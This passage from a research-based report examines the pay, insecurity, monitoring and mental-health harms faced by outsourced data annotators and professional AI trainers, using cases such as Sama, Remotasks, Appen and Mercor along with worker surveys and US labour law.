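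Sales may become an even poorer guide to the amount of work. According to 茄子, Mercor expects its gross margin to rise to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Direct costs, mostly contractors' pay, would fall from 67% of revenue to 44% by 2030, so Mercor could increase its sales by half without paying its contractors more in total.

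## Pay and conditions of outsourced annotators and raters

For an hour of annotation, a developer can pay several times what the annotator takes home. The best-documented case is the work done for OpenAI in Nairobi by Sama, an outsourcing firm with annotators in Kenya, Uganda and India.

### Sama's contracts with OpenAI

In late 2021 OpenAI was building a detector for text about violence, hate and sexual abuse, which it wanted to use to filter ChatGPT's answers and remove such text from training data. To get labelled examples for training the detector, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of them graphic descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide. These details come from Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), a TIME investigation that draws on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four people who worked on the project.

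About three dozen people did the work, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or 2.2 to 3.6 minutes for each. Sama put the number at 70, or almost eight minutes for each.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior annotators, who made up most of the teams, earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the people who checked their work could earn up to $2. Sama told Perrigo workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. It also said the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

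The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, which makes it possible to estimate what better pay would have cost:

Hours: $200,000 / $12.50 = 16,000

Doubling take-home pay of $1.32: 16,000 × $1.32 = $21,120

Doubling take-home pay of $2: 16,000 × $2 = $32,000

Doubling everyone's take-home pay would therefore have added between 11% and 16% to the contract price, if Sama had passed on only the extra wages. The actual increase would have been somewhat larger, because higher pay means more tax and because each billed hour also paid for some of a supervisor's time. If Sama had kept the same ratio of price to wages, OpenAI's bill would have doubled too.

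Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said that OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories for a separate project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Most annotators moved to other projects and lost their monthly bonus for handling explicit material, which was about $70 on top of a basic salary of about $170. Others lost their jobs.

### How low effective hourly pay arises

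Sama's annotators earned a salary, but online platforms usually pay by the task. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who lives in Medellín, Colombia, works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task, according to Rojas's *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (2025), a report for the news agency AFP. Hourly earnings at such rates depend on how long the tasks actually take and how much unpaid time the work involves.

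A hypothetical annotator in the United States works for a platform that advertises $15 an hour but pays $1.25 per task, on the assumption that each task takes five minutes. She completes 240 tasks in one week.

| What happens | Earnings | Hours | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The week goes as advertised | $300 | 20 | $15.00 |
| Each task takes six minutes instead of five | $300 | 24 | $12.50 |
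| She spends three hours on unpaid qualification tests | $300 | 27 | $11.11 |
| She waits five hours for tasks to appear | $300 | 32 | $9.38 |
| The platform rejects 12 tasks | $285 | 32 | $8.91 |
| The platform closes her account and keeps $100 | $185 | 32 | $5.78 |

Each line includes the effects of those above it. The first four problems are each modest, but together they cost her 41% of the advertised rate. The closed account then brings her pay below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which does not cover independent contractors.

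Charisse, a 23-year-old in the Philippines, spent four hours on a task that was supposed to pay $2 on Remotasks, Scale AI's platform. She received 30 cents, or less than eight cents an hour, according to The Washington Post's *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in 'digital sweatshops'* (2023), quoted by Rosano. A former worker for Outlier, another Scale platform, described tasks that paid nothing unless the worker made a model misbehave within two hours.

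No platform records waiting as work, so it is harder to see from outside. Alejandra (a pseudonym), a social sciences graduate in Peru, worked for Appen six to nine hours a day, including unpaid training. She aimed to earn $10 to $15 a day, which is $1.11 to $2.50 an hour, but on some days she made $1 or $3. Tasks often appeared in the evening and disappeared within moments because so many people were competing for them, so she kept checking her phone and sometimes worked past 2 a.m.

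Scale told Rojas that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in every country where it operates. That could be true for the time Scale counts as work, even if workers earn less than the minimum wage per hour once uncounted time is included.

### Closed accounts and country exits

Alejandra's story comes from Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates platforms on how they treat workers. In September 2024 she earned $30 in a day, the most the platform allowed her, and the next morning she could no longer log in. An automated email listed possible reasons, such as working from another country, hiding her location or producing poor work. She denied all of them, and four months later she still had no explanation.

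Platforms do face fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which people elsewhere, usually in poorer countries, do the work through American or European accounts and split the pay with the account owners. An equal split halves the worker's hourly pay, though half of a US rate may still be more than the local rate. Automatic checks for this fraud can also flag honest workers, who then have to prove their innocence through a support system that may not reply. Of the workers Fairwork surveyed, 40% didn't know they could appeal.

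Remotasks told Kenyan users by email that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location" from 8 March 2024. The email, quoted in Wanga's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (2024), promised payment for completed work. Gold, citing the news site Rest of World, reports that workers in Nigeria and Pakistan lost access in the same month.

According to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces, the payment service AirTM froze workers' funds over claims that the workers had obtained the money improperly, then returned it to Remotasks. But Scale told Rojas that it had paid for every completed task and had closed Kenyan accounts for breaking its rules. The explanation for the closures is hard to reconcile with the email, which gave location as the reason and accused nobody of wrongdoing, although Scale may have closed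 some accounts before it left the country.

Workers outside Scale have reported similar problems. A workers' group told 404 Media that at least dozens of people had suddenly lost access to Mechanical Turk, and that some had also lost access to money they had already earned (*Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work*).

### Surveys of platform workers

The largest recent survey, by Fairwork, gathered responses from 776 workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025. It covered 16 platforms, including some for translation and freelance design, so not all of the workers train AI. About 31% had gone unpaid for some work, 38% had at some point waited for late payments, and 35% felt secure about their earnings all or most of the time. Platform work was the main source of income for 58%.

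Fairwork also gives each platform up to ten points for meeting minimum standards. Prolific scored 5, Appen 3, Remotasks 2, Clickworker 1, and Mechanical Turk and Microworkers 0. A missing point means Fairwork found too little evidence that the platform met a standard, which does not prove that the platform violated it. Remotasks scored 1 in 2023 and has since begun paying workers for time spent loading and reading a task before labelling. It still received no points for pay, so Fairwork could not confirm Scale's statement about minimum wages.

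The main source for the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by AWU-CWA (a union of Google workers and its parent union) and the campaign group TechEquity. It surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance such as food aid, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

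Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. For a worker on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours would reduce effective hourly pay from $15 to $11.76. Among the 22 people who had calculated their effective pay, 73% believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. More than half of all respondents took qualification tests without pay. Platforms or vendors had suspended 31% of respondents, nearly always without pay.

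Independent contractors had a median wage of $20.50, close to the $21 for full-time employees and well above the $14.60 for part-time employees. But 56% of the contractors trained without pay, compared with 10% of the full-time employees.

### The people who rate Google's products

Many of the American respondents worked for Telus and GlobalLogic, which supply people to rate Google's search results and AI answers. One Telus rater compared the results of two versions of the search algorithm, much as an annotator compares two chatbot answers. He earned $14 an hour in Missouri, where the minimum wage was $13.75, and expected to lose the job when the minimum rose to $15. A colleague in Virginia earned the same rate, or about $12 after tax.

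The raters complained mainly about time. Each task has an average estimated time, and a Telus worker said that raters earn nothing for going over it. A rater might have five minutes to check whether a long YouTube video breaks the rules. At $14 an hour, a rater who takes ten minutes earns $1.17 for the task, or $7 an hour. Skimming the video and guessing protects the rater's pay but makes the label less reliable. Among respondents with such time estimates, more than half said that the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

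One GlobalLogic rater said the company expected 97% accuracy, although the guidelines didn't cover many of the answers the rater had to judge. Google had earlier encouraged raters to skip specialised material they didn't understand, but in late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they did understand. Low pay is therefore only one of the working conditions that could add noise to the data, and probably not the most important.

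Google told Rojas that GlobalLogic, as the employer, is responsible for its workers' conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers and requires them to follow a code of conduct. Anthropic said it requires that the people who label its data be paid at least $16 an hour. That is slightly above the survey's median, but a worker's real hourly pay depends on whether time spent waiting and taking tests is paid.

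### Office work in the Philippines

Employment in an office removes some of these problems. In a second study, Fairwork (2025) examined Appen's site in Imus, south of Manila, where about 1,400 people labelled data and moderated content in September 2024. With Appen's cooperation, Fairwork surveyed 129 workers and interviewed 14.

Workers there earn 16,223 pesos ($278) a month, plus a legally required extra month's salary each year. Their basic daily rate is 15% above the regional minimum wage and, with allowances, comes to about $1.59 an hour. Appen generally pays on time and in full. But 57% of those surveyed worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs, and Fairwork did not find enough evidence that the pay amounts to a living wage.

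When a client ends a project or sends less work, Appen puts workers in this office on "mandatory time off" without pay or benefits. Managers said this usually lasts no more than a week, but a worker whom Fairwork calls Marites, who has worked there on and off for nearly six years, said it had sometimes lasted months. Workers with less than a year's service have no paid leave, so they make up for sick days by working on their rest days.

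Some projects also require eight hours of "tool time", a measure of active work that stops counting after two minutes of inactivity. Workers said they were afraid to take their paid breaks. Marites said she and her colleagues move one another's mice when one of them goes to the toilet.

Fairwork gave the site 4 points out of 10. Appen made 15 changes during the assessment, including introducing a monthly forum for workers and ending the use of software that monitored remote staff. The changes did not include permanent contracts or paid leave for new staff, though managers described both as near-term goals.

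### Smaller studies and what the samples can show

Other projects rely on testimony. The Data Workers' Inquiry has published work by 19 data workers in countries including Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Brazil, who chose their own questions and formats. One contributor in Venezuela said he was paid in gift cards and had to arrange exchanges to turn them into money (Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, *Data Workers' Inquiry*). Equidem, a labour rights group, based a May 2025 report on interviews with 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025).

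| Source | Sample | Places | How it found people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwork, platform ratings | 776 survey responses | 100 countries | Mostly through the platforms themselves |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 survey responses, 15 interviews | United States | Social media and worker networks |
| Fairwork, Appen | 129 survey responses, 14 interviews | Imus, Philippines | Flyers, notices and company email |
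| Data Workers' Inquiry | 19 worker-researchers | Nine countries | Invited to study their own workplaces |

None of these is a random sample. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's survey, so the American percentages may make conditions look worse than they are for data workers as a whole. Other biases run in the opposite direction. Fairwork excluded people with less than a month on a platform, which leaves out anyone who took unpaid tests and never got work. Recruiting through a platform also misses people whose accounts the platform has closed. Confidentiality agreements may discourage others from answering.

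The surveys are therefore reliable evidence that non-payment, unpaid waiting and sudden suspensions happen at many companies, but their percentages apply only to the workers who answered. None of these studies focuses on India or China, although Sama employs annotators in India and Appen has offices in both countries.

### Harm to mental health

All four Sama employees Perrigo interviewed said reading the OpenAI passages had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. They could see counsellors, but said the sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to keep working. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty and that there was a limit on exposure.

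People who work with images and video give similar accounts. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told Rojas that he had spent whole days outlining the wounds of dead people in crime-scene photographs, with no mental health support. Michael Geoffrey Asia annotated pornography for eight hours a day, then worked a second job playing the part of a chatbot in sexual conversations. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress and could no longer have a normal sexual relationship with his wife. In Nairobi, contributors to the Data Workers' Inquiry described taking dangerous drugs to cope with the violence they had to review.

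Figures on psychological harm are scarcer. A 2025 Equidem survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety and depression, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. One person can report several incidents, so the count doesn't show what share of the workers were harmed. None of these studies compares annotators with similar people in other jobs, so it is also hard to separate the effect of the material from that of insecure work and low pay. The studies give good reason to believe that the work harms some people, but they don't provide a reliable rate.

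Employers' protections vary a lot. In the American survey, 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support. Most people who handled sensitive content could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign the consent form. A Telus rater who had seen videos of people dying and of cats being tortured said opting out might leave them with no tasks. Scale says it warns workers in advance, lets them stop at any time and provides an anonymous hotline.

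Appen's programme in the Philippines is more generous. Since November 2024, content moderators have had ten extra days of paid leave a year, access to counselling and a tool that blurs images. They still have to remove the blur from images they can't judge otherwise. Counselling continues for two weeks after a worker leaves, whereas the union federation UNI Global recommends at least 24 months.

### Evidence that the jobs help people

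In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) put the average package for Sama's entry-level staff at $301 a month including benefits, which they describe as about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Over a month of 22 nine-hour days, that is $1.52 an hour, the same as the minimum wage Perrigo gives for a receptionist in Nairobi. Kenya has more than one minimum wage, so the same pay can look generous or barely legal depending on which one it is compared with.

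A better test is to compare how people fared with the job and how they would have fared without it. Atkin and colleagues, working with Sama, randomly divided 1,115 young applicants to its training programme into three groups. They turned away 281 people, trained 286 without referring them to Sama for a job, and trained and referred 548. About half of the last group went on to work there. The final interviews took place an average of about two and a half years after the start.

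People with training and a referral earned 37% more than the control group, who were turned away. The earnings gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. People with a referral also had an unemployment rate 10 percentage points lower and were more satisfied with their lives. Training alone produced no significant increase in earnings, so the benefit came from the jobs. Former Sama workers also earned more than the control group. This suggests that the experience had some value elsewhere, though people who got and left such jobs may have differed from the others to begin with.

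This is much stronger causal evidence than any of the surveys. But the referred group also worked 22% more hours, so average earnings per hour rose by only about 12% (1.37 / 1.22 = 1.12). Most of the gain came from more work, in a city where 60% of the applicants had been unemployed at the start. The study took place before the OpenAI contract, when Sama's staff mainly tagged images and sorted data in a formal office, with health care and a pension. The study can't show whether reading about child abuse for $1.32 an hour leaves people better off, or whether piecework on a platform has the same benefits as a salaried job.

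Some workers also have good reasons to prefer this work. In the American survey, 34% of respondents had a disability, and several said illness or caring duties prevented them from working outside the home. Abdi (a pseudonym), a Kenyan graduate who began on Remotasks and now freelances on several platforms, told Fairwork that flexible hours had let him earn money while he studied. When the Sama contract ended, one annotator objected to losing the work because the team relied on it to support their families. Most of the American workers who liked the flexibility wanted to keep it and have better conditions.

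### Has AI feedback reduced exposure to disturbing material?

AI feedback has replaced people in some of this work. In Constitutional AI, a model chose the less harmful answer in each pair, so no annotator had to read those pairs. A developer could now have a model label most passages like those OpenAI sent to Nairobi and ask people to check only the doubtful ones. People would then read fewer passages, but those might well be the most ambiguous and upsetting.

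Workers are still exposed to harmful content in other ways because developers want people to provoke and test their models. Even in Constitutional AI, people wrote many of the prompts designed to draw harmful answers, and Anthropic hired workers for adversarial testing of Claude Opus 5 in 2026. Workers suing Scale say they had to talk to a chatbot about how to murder or poison someone. In the 2025 American survey, 70% of respondents said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content.

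In March 2026 Meta paused its work with Sama after allegations that annotators had to watch private footage from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people in bathrooms or having sex, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026). Meta then ended the contract.

These reports show that exposure continued into 2025 and probably 2026, but they don't give the number of people or hours involved. Fewer people may be reading disturbing text for each model while developers train and test more models, so the total could have risen or fallen.

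## Pay and conditions of professionals hired as AI trainers

The professionals who write rubrics and invent simulated workplaces earn much more per hour than Sama's annotators did, but few can count on steady work. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York magazine.

### Who they are and how vendors recruit them

Many of the people Dzieza interviewed had already lost work. Katya, the former journalist who wrote model answers for Mercor, had seen AI take over much of her work in content marketing. Chris, a television producer, lost a regular job drafting episodes of an unscripted show and later found out the company was using ChatGPT to write them. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, says 85% of her work disappeared within a year.

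People who take this work have few alternatives in the wider job market. Handshake, a recruitment site for people starting their careers, reported in August 2025 that job postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26%.

Mercor uses AI to interview applicants. One applicant, Katya, spoke on camera to an AI with a male voice, called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. An extra AI interview costs a vendor very little, so vendors have no reason to limit interviews to the number of people they need. Katya has applied for dozens of jobs and got three of them.

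### Advertised rates and actual hours

On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks these platforms, listed 4,968 openings. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour, and the typical range was $35 to $150 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). These figures include transcription and basic annotation. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that median rates for expert work depend heavily on the platform.

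| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 15 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 18 |

Some platforms hire mainly in poorer countries, which explains part of the gap. But even among roles open to US residents, Surge AI advertises a median of $300 for law, medicine and finance combined, while Volga Partners advertises $24. The two may be recruiting different kinds of professionals within those fields, such as surgeons and bookkeepers. The job board earns commission on some sign-ups, so it benefits if the work looks attractive, although it takes the rates from the platforms' own listings.

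An open listing doesn't guarantee that work is available. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) includes a $50-an-hour role for software engineers that had been listed for nine months.

Mercor's payments in mid-2026 implied that each contractor worked about ten hours a week on average. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* gives the daily payments that Mercor reported in October 2025. At the $95 average hourly rate that Foody had given a month earlier, those payments would cover less than four hours of work a week for each contractor.

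These averages hide large differences between contractors. One playwright was making $10,000 a month, which would take about 24 hours a week at $95 an hour, while other contractors went months without a project.

### Why projects stop without warning

Katya's first Mercor project paused two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for the first and last month's rent on a flat. Mercor's next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, and the introductory call was 45 minutes after she signed.

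People in the industry told Dzieza that this pattern starts with the developers. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which hires chemists. Once the chemists have produced a batch, work pauses while the developer tests its effect on the model. The developer may then want more data, data only from organic chemists, or no more at all.

Contractors' pay can also be cut when a customer changes its order. Suppose a vendor agrees to supply 1,000 tasks for $360,000 and expects each one to take four hours at $60 an hour, for a total of $240,000 in pay. If new instructions raise the time per task to six hours, total pay rises to $360,000 and the vendor has nothing left. To restore its margin without renegotiating, the vendor can cut pay to $40 an hour or insist that contractors still finish each task in four hours.

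Vendors could absorb some of this uncertainty by paying workers between batches, but they hire them as independent contractors and owe them nothing for that time. A senior employee of one major vendor told Dzieza that every vendor avoids making promises to workers, partly because developers give vendors so little notice.

Some workers are not told when a job has ended. People on DataAnnotation, Surge AI's platform, log in to find no tasks so often that they call it "the dash of death". A Texan with a master's degree in divinity, who had been teaching voice models to respond with suitable emotion, realised he had lost his job only when the support button stopped working too.

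### Racing for tasks

Even an active project may not have enough work for everyone on it. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead in Slack, a workplace chat app. Workers then dropped what they were doing to complete as many tasks as they could before they ran out, and Katya started leaving dinner when she heard a notification.

Having more workers than tasks helps a vendor meet deadlines because each batch finishes quickly, but the workers aren't paid while they wait. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, spent five weeks waiting for a project that always seemed about to start. When tasks finally appeared at seven in the evening, she worked as many hours as she could before bed and ended up screaming at her son over something he needed for school.

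### Shrinking time limits and unpaid work

Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to said pay fell, requirements grew and time limits shrank as projects went on. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, but she also had to find requests that the model failed. She had the same amount of time and was paid $8 an hour less.

The target time for one retail expert's tasks fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. If she was paid $60 an hour for the target time, her pay per task would have fallen from $480 to $210. If each task still took her eight hours, she would have been earning about $26 an hour by the end, even though the advertised rate had not changed.

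Mercor measures working time with Insightful, a program that records what people do on their computers. The program can classify some of that time as "unproductive", and Mercor may then dock their pay for it. If Chris didn't type for a few minutes, he received a message asking whether he had been working. He saw colleagues admit in Slack that they had exceeded the target time and disappear from the project the next day. He therefore began switching Insightful off while he read instructions, and if he ran over the target, he finished the task unpaid.

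Underreporting hours makes the records misleading. If Chris takes five hours over a task but records only three and a half, a manager has evidence that three and a half hours is enough. The next worker may face the same target or a lower one.

Vendors say they need the software to count hours accurately and to catch people who use AI. They forbid AI use because customers are paying for human expertise. But tight limits also make using AI more tempting. The retail expert switched Insightful off and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to make her requests harder for a model to answer. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

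Three former members of Mercor's permanent staff described similar pressure in Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, saying that unrealistic deadlines kept some teams at their desks until 2 a.m. A spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that the company is open with candidates about how intense the work is.

### Secrecy about the client

Managers hide the developer's name and use codenames for projects. Contractors who learn the client's identity are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets contractors describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in a field for "a top AI lab". In public forums, some replace a project's codename with one they have invented, such as "Poe" for a project named Raven.

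Developers have a good reason for some of this secrecy, because a list of tasks would reveal a model's weaknesses to competitors. But Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that it also holds down pay. A lawyer who has written 200 successful rubrics can't show them to another vendor to ask for a higher rate.

Secrecy also makes it harder to refuse unwanted work. A lawsuit filed in December 2025 alleges that one contractor accepted a Mercor project before learning that it involved recording himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked losing access to the platform if he withdrew.

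### The Meta project: the same work for $5 less

Mercor ended Musen, a 5,000-person Meta project, in November 2025, though it had told contractors that the project would last until the end of the year. Some contractors told Forbes that they reviewed video and audio from Reels, the short-video service on Facebook and Instagram. Others told Business Insider that they ranked answers from different models. Much of this was ordinary annotation, though some of the people doing it were professionals such as Lindsay.

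It then cancelled Musen because of "scope changes", removed the workers from Slack, and invited them to join a project called Nova. Workers who took up the offer said the tasks were the same, but the 24% pay cut, from $21 to $16 an hour, meant working longer for the same money:

Extra hours needed to earn the same amount: $21 / $16 − 1 = 31%

Someone who had worked 30 hours a week would now need more than 39 to make the same $630. The email inviting people to Nova promised steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours, so some may have kept their income by working longer. One worker said many had wanted to boycott the project but couldn't afford to.

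The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Dzieza quotes a supervisor who wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could stay. Minimum-wage law protects them only if they are legally employees rather than independent contractors, and workers are disputing their classification as contractors in court.

Workers who joined Nova found that Mercor had deleted most of the Slack channels, including the help channel, and had turned off private messages. One worker's email to the support team reached everyone on the project, and more than a thousand people began replying to one another.

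Mercor told Business Insider that the publication's information was "inaccurate" but would not say which part. It added that it tells people from the start that the work is temporary. Meta declined to comment, so it isn't clear whether Meta paid less for Nova or Mercor kept the difference.

Musen also shows that Foody's $95 average is a poor guide to a typical contractor's pay. If 5,000 of 30,000 people earned $21 and everyone worked the same hours, the other 25,000 would have to average about $110 for the overall average to be $95.

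### The March 2026 data breach

Mercor collected large amounts of personal data through its hiring and monitoring. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, free software that many companies use to connect their applications to AI models. The code collected login details. Mercor was among the victims and described itself as "one of thousands" of affected companies (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

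Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm suing the company, gives a breakdown based on public reports:

| Data allegedly taken | Amount |
|---|---|
| Résumés, contact details and Social Security numbers | 211 GB |
| Interview recordings and identity documents | About 3,000 GB |
| Source code and internal systems data | 939 GB |

Nearly three-quarters of the total would therefore be recordings and identity documents. Workers can't change their faces or voices the way they can change a stolen password. The firm's complaint also alleges that the stolen data included screenshots that Insightful took on people's own computers. Mercor has confirmed the breach but didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about what Lapsus$ claimed to have taken.

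The first lawsuits followed on 1 April. One alleges that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. That is more than the number of people who work on the platform in a typical week. A Texas case also names the maker of LiteLLM as a defendant, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

Hausfeld's case, filed on 21 April, goes beyond security, alleging that Mercor used AI to score applicants and built employment profiles that they couldn't properly see, correct or challenge. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* describes a similar claim, that Mercor unlawfully shared background checks with partners. Even if a court finds that Mercor could not have prevented the hack, it would still have to decide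 whether the company was entitled to use the data in these ways.

Gazetteer SF later reported that at least seven class actions over the breach were still pending, and that Meta had paused its contracts with Mercor in April because of the breach. Contractors on Meta's projects may have lost work as well as personal data. Hagberg told Nolan that Mercor had acted promptly to contain the incident and had outside experts investigating it. A former employee blamed the breach on a "culture of speed over security".

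### Workers who value the job

Some contractors are pleased with the work. One told Advisor Perspectives that they would never again make as much money. Katya enjoyed experimenting with the models on her first project, which she said felt "like having a real job". Workers who joined Mercor early said it paid better than other platforms and gave them human supervisors they could ask for help. For writers, Mercor's advertised $75 to $150 an hour is more than many editorial projects pay, according to Moneywise's *Workers are treated like cattle*.

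Hagberg told Dzieza that many complaints come from people who expected a full-time job and got project work that can pause or end at any time. This describes the contract fairly, but it is a better response to complaints about cancelled projects than to those about falling pay or hours that people feel unable to record.

Like the surveys of annotators, Dzieza's interviews may include too many people with a grievance. People who work ten well-paid hours a week alongside a full-time job probably have less reason to contact a reporter. The interviews are good evidence of how these practices work, but not of how many contractors they harm.

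### Professionals and outsourced annotators compared

| | Outsourced annotators | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $1.32 to $2 after tax at Sama; $15 median in the US survey | $50 median in adverts, with some platforms above $100 for experts |
| Security | Employment in some offices; none on most platforms | Usually none |
| Monitoring | At Appen's Philippine office, a timer that stops after two idle minutes | At Mercor, software on the worker's own computer |
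| Bargaining power | Little, because many people can do the work | Scarcer skills, but no way to show past work |

Professionals earn much more per hour, but irregular work can leave them with only slightly more over a year. A professional who works ten hours a week at $95 an hour for half the year makes $24,700. The median respondent in the American survey of data workers would make $22,620 by working 29 paid hours every week. The professional has far more time for another job, if that job allows for tasks that appear without notice.

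Experts with scarce skills should have more power to refuse bad terms, and because rates vary widely, a lawyer may gain a lot by changing platforms. But vendors deliberately keep more approved workers than they need. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, argues that these workers are easier to replace than Uber drivers, who must at least be in the city where they work. However, a vendor that wants an expert in California employment law has less freedom to recruit elsewhere than one that wants captions for videos.

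### Are they training their replacements?

Many contractors think they are training AI to replace them. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, jokes to friends that she is training AI to take her job, according to Futurism. A documentary-maker described the work to Mimi as "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave".

There is some evidence that contractors make their own training work unnecessary. The linguist who could no longer find requests that the model failed at had been out of work for five months when Dzieza wrote about him. But his project ended because one developer no longer needed his rubrics, and other employers may still have been hiring linguists.

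There is weaker evidence that people lose their original professions because they train AI. Chris lost work to ChatGPT before he joined Mercor, so the data he produced there can't have been the cause. Katya and Lindsay had also lost work before they signed up. Their experiences show that AI can displace professionals and that some of them then turn to training it. To find out whether expert data speeds up this displacement, a researcher could compare employment in fields where developers bought a lot of it with employment in similar fields where they bought little, but developers keep those purchases secret.

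Accepting AI training work can be sensible for each professional even when it harms the profession, because refusing would do little to protect any one person. Suppose a developer pays 500 illustrators $5,000 each for training data, and the resulting model reduces the income of all 50,000 illustrators in the market by $1,000 each. Each of the 500 gains $4,000 overall, but the profession receives $2.5 million and loses $50 million. An illustrator who refuses still loses the $1,000 if someone else takes the place.

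Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who studies automation, worries about this kind of competition among sellers. He compares the trainers to weavers before the industrial revolution, self-employed artisans who controlled their own time. Mechanisation forced many of them into factory jobs with longer hours and lower pay. On this view, professionals could still have work after AI takes over part of their job, but as constantly monitored contractors who correct a model's output.

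Foody told Advisor Perspectives that Mercor plans to expand its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude", and even three orders of magnitude would mean 30 million people. That growth wouldn't necessarily help people whose fields a model has already learned. The openings the linguist found were all for other professions, most of which take years to qualify for.

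## Lawsuits, labour law and organising by data workers

Data workers who want to sue over pay or working conditions must first establish who employs them. Vendors often treat workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, and developers say they never hired the workers. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for paying its annotators in Nairobi, and Google says much the same about GlobalLogic's raters.

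A freelancer on Mercor or Outlier has to show that she is really the vendor's employee, but Sama's staff already had employment contracts. The main question in their Kenyan cases is whether Meta, Sama's client, shares responsibility for how Sama treated them.

### When a contractor is legally an employee

California uses the ABC test, which its Supreme Court adopted in 2018 and its legislature extended the following year. A worker counts as an employee unless the hiring company proves all three of these points:

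- A: the company does not control or direct how the person works.
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business.
- C: the person has an established independent business doing the same kind of work.

Mercor's monitoring software and target times would count against it on point A. Point B may be even harder for a data vendor to meet, because producing training data looks like its usual business. A vendor could reply that its real business is matching professionals with clients. On point C, a physician may run her own practice, but its business is medicine rather than writing rubrics.

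California exempts some licensed professionals, including practising lawyers and accountants, from the ABC test. For them, courts use an older test that weighs several factors, chiefly the hiring company's control over the work. It is debatable whether a lawyer who writes rubrics for a model is practising law.

Suppose a contractor in California earns $16 an hour for 30 hours a week and spends another five hours on unpaid training. If she is legally an employee, the vendor owes her the state minimum wage, $16.90 in 2026, for every hour:

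Unpaid training: 5 × $16.90 = $84.50

Shortfall on paid hours: 30 × $0.90 = $27.00

Total owed: $111.50 a week

An expert paid $95 an hour could still claim the $84.50, because California applies the minimum wage to each hour separately. The expert would have no minimum-wage claim under federal law, which averages pay over the week.

A ruling that data workers are a vendor's employees doesn't make the developer liable. California makes some companies share responsibility for the wages of workers a contractor supplies, but only for work done on the company's own premises or worksite, and most data workers work from home.

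### Lawsuits in the United States

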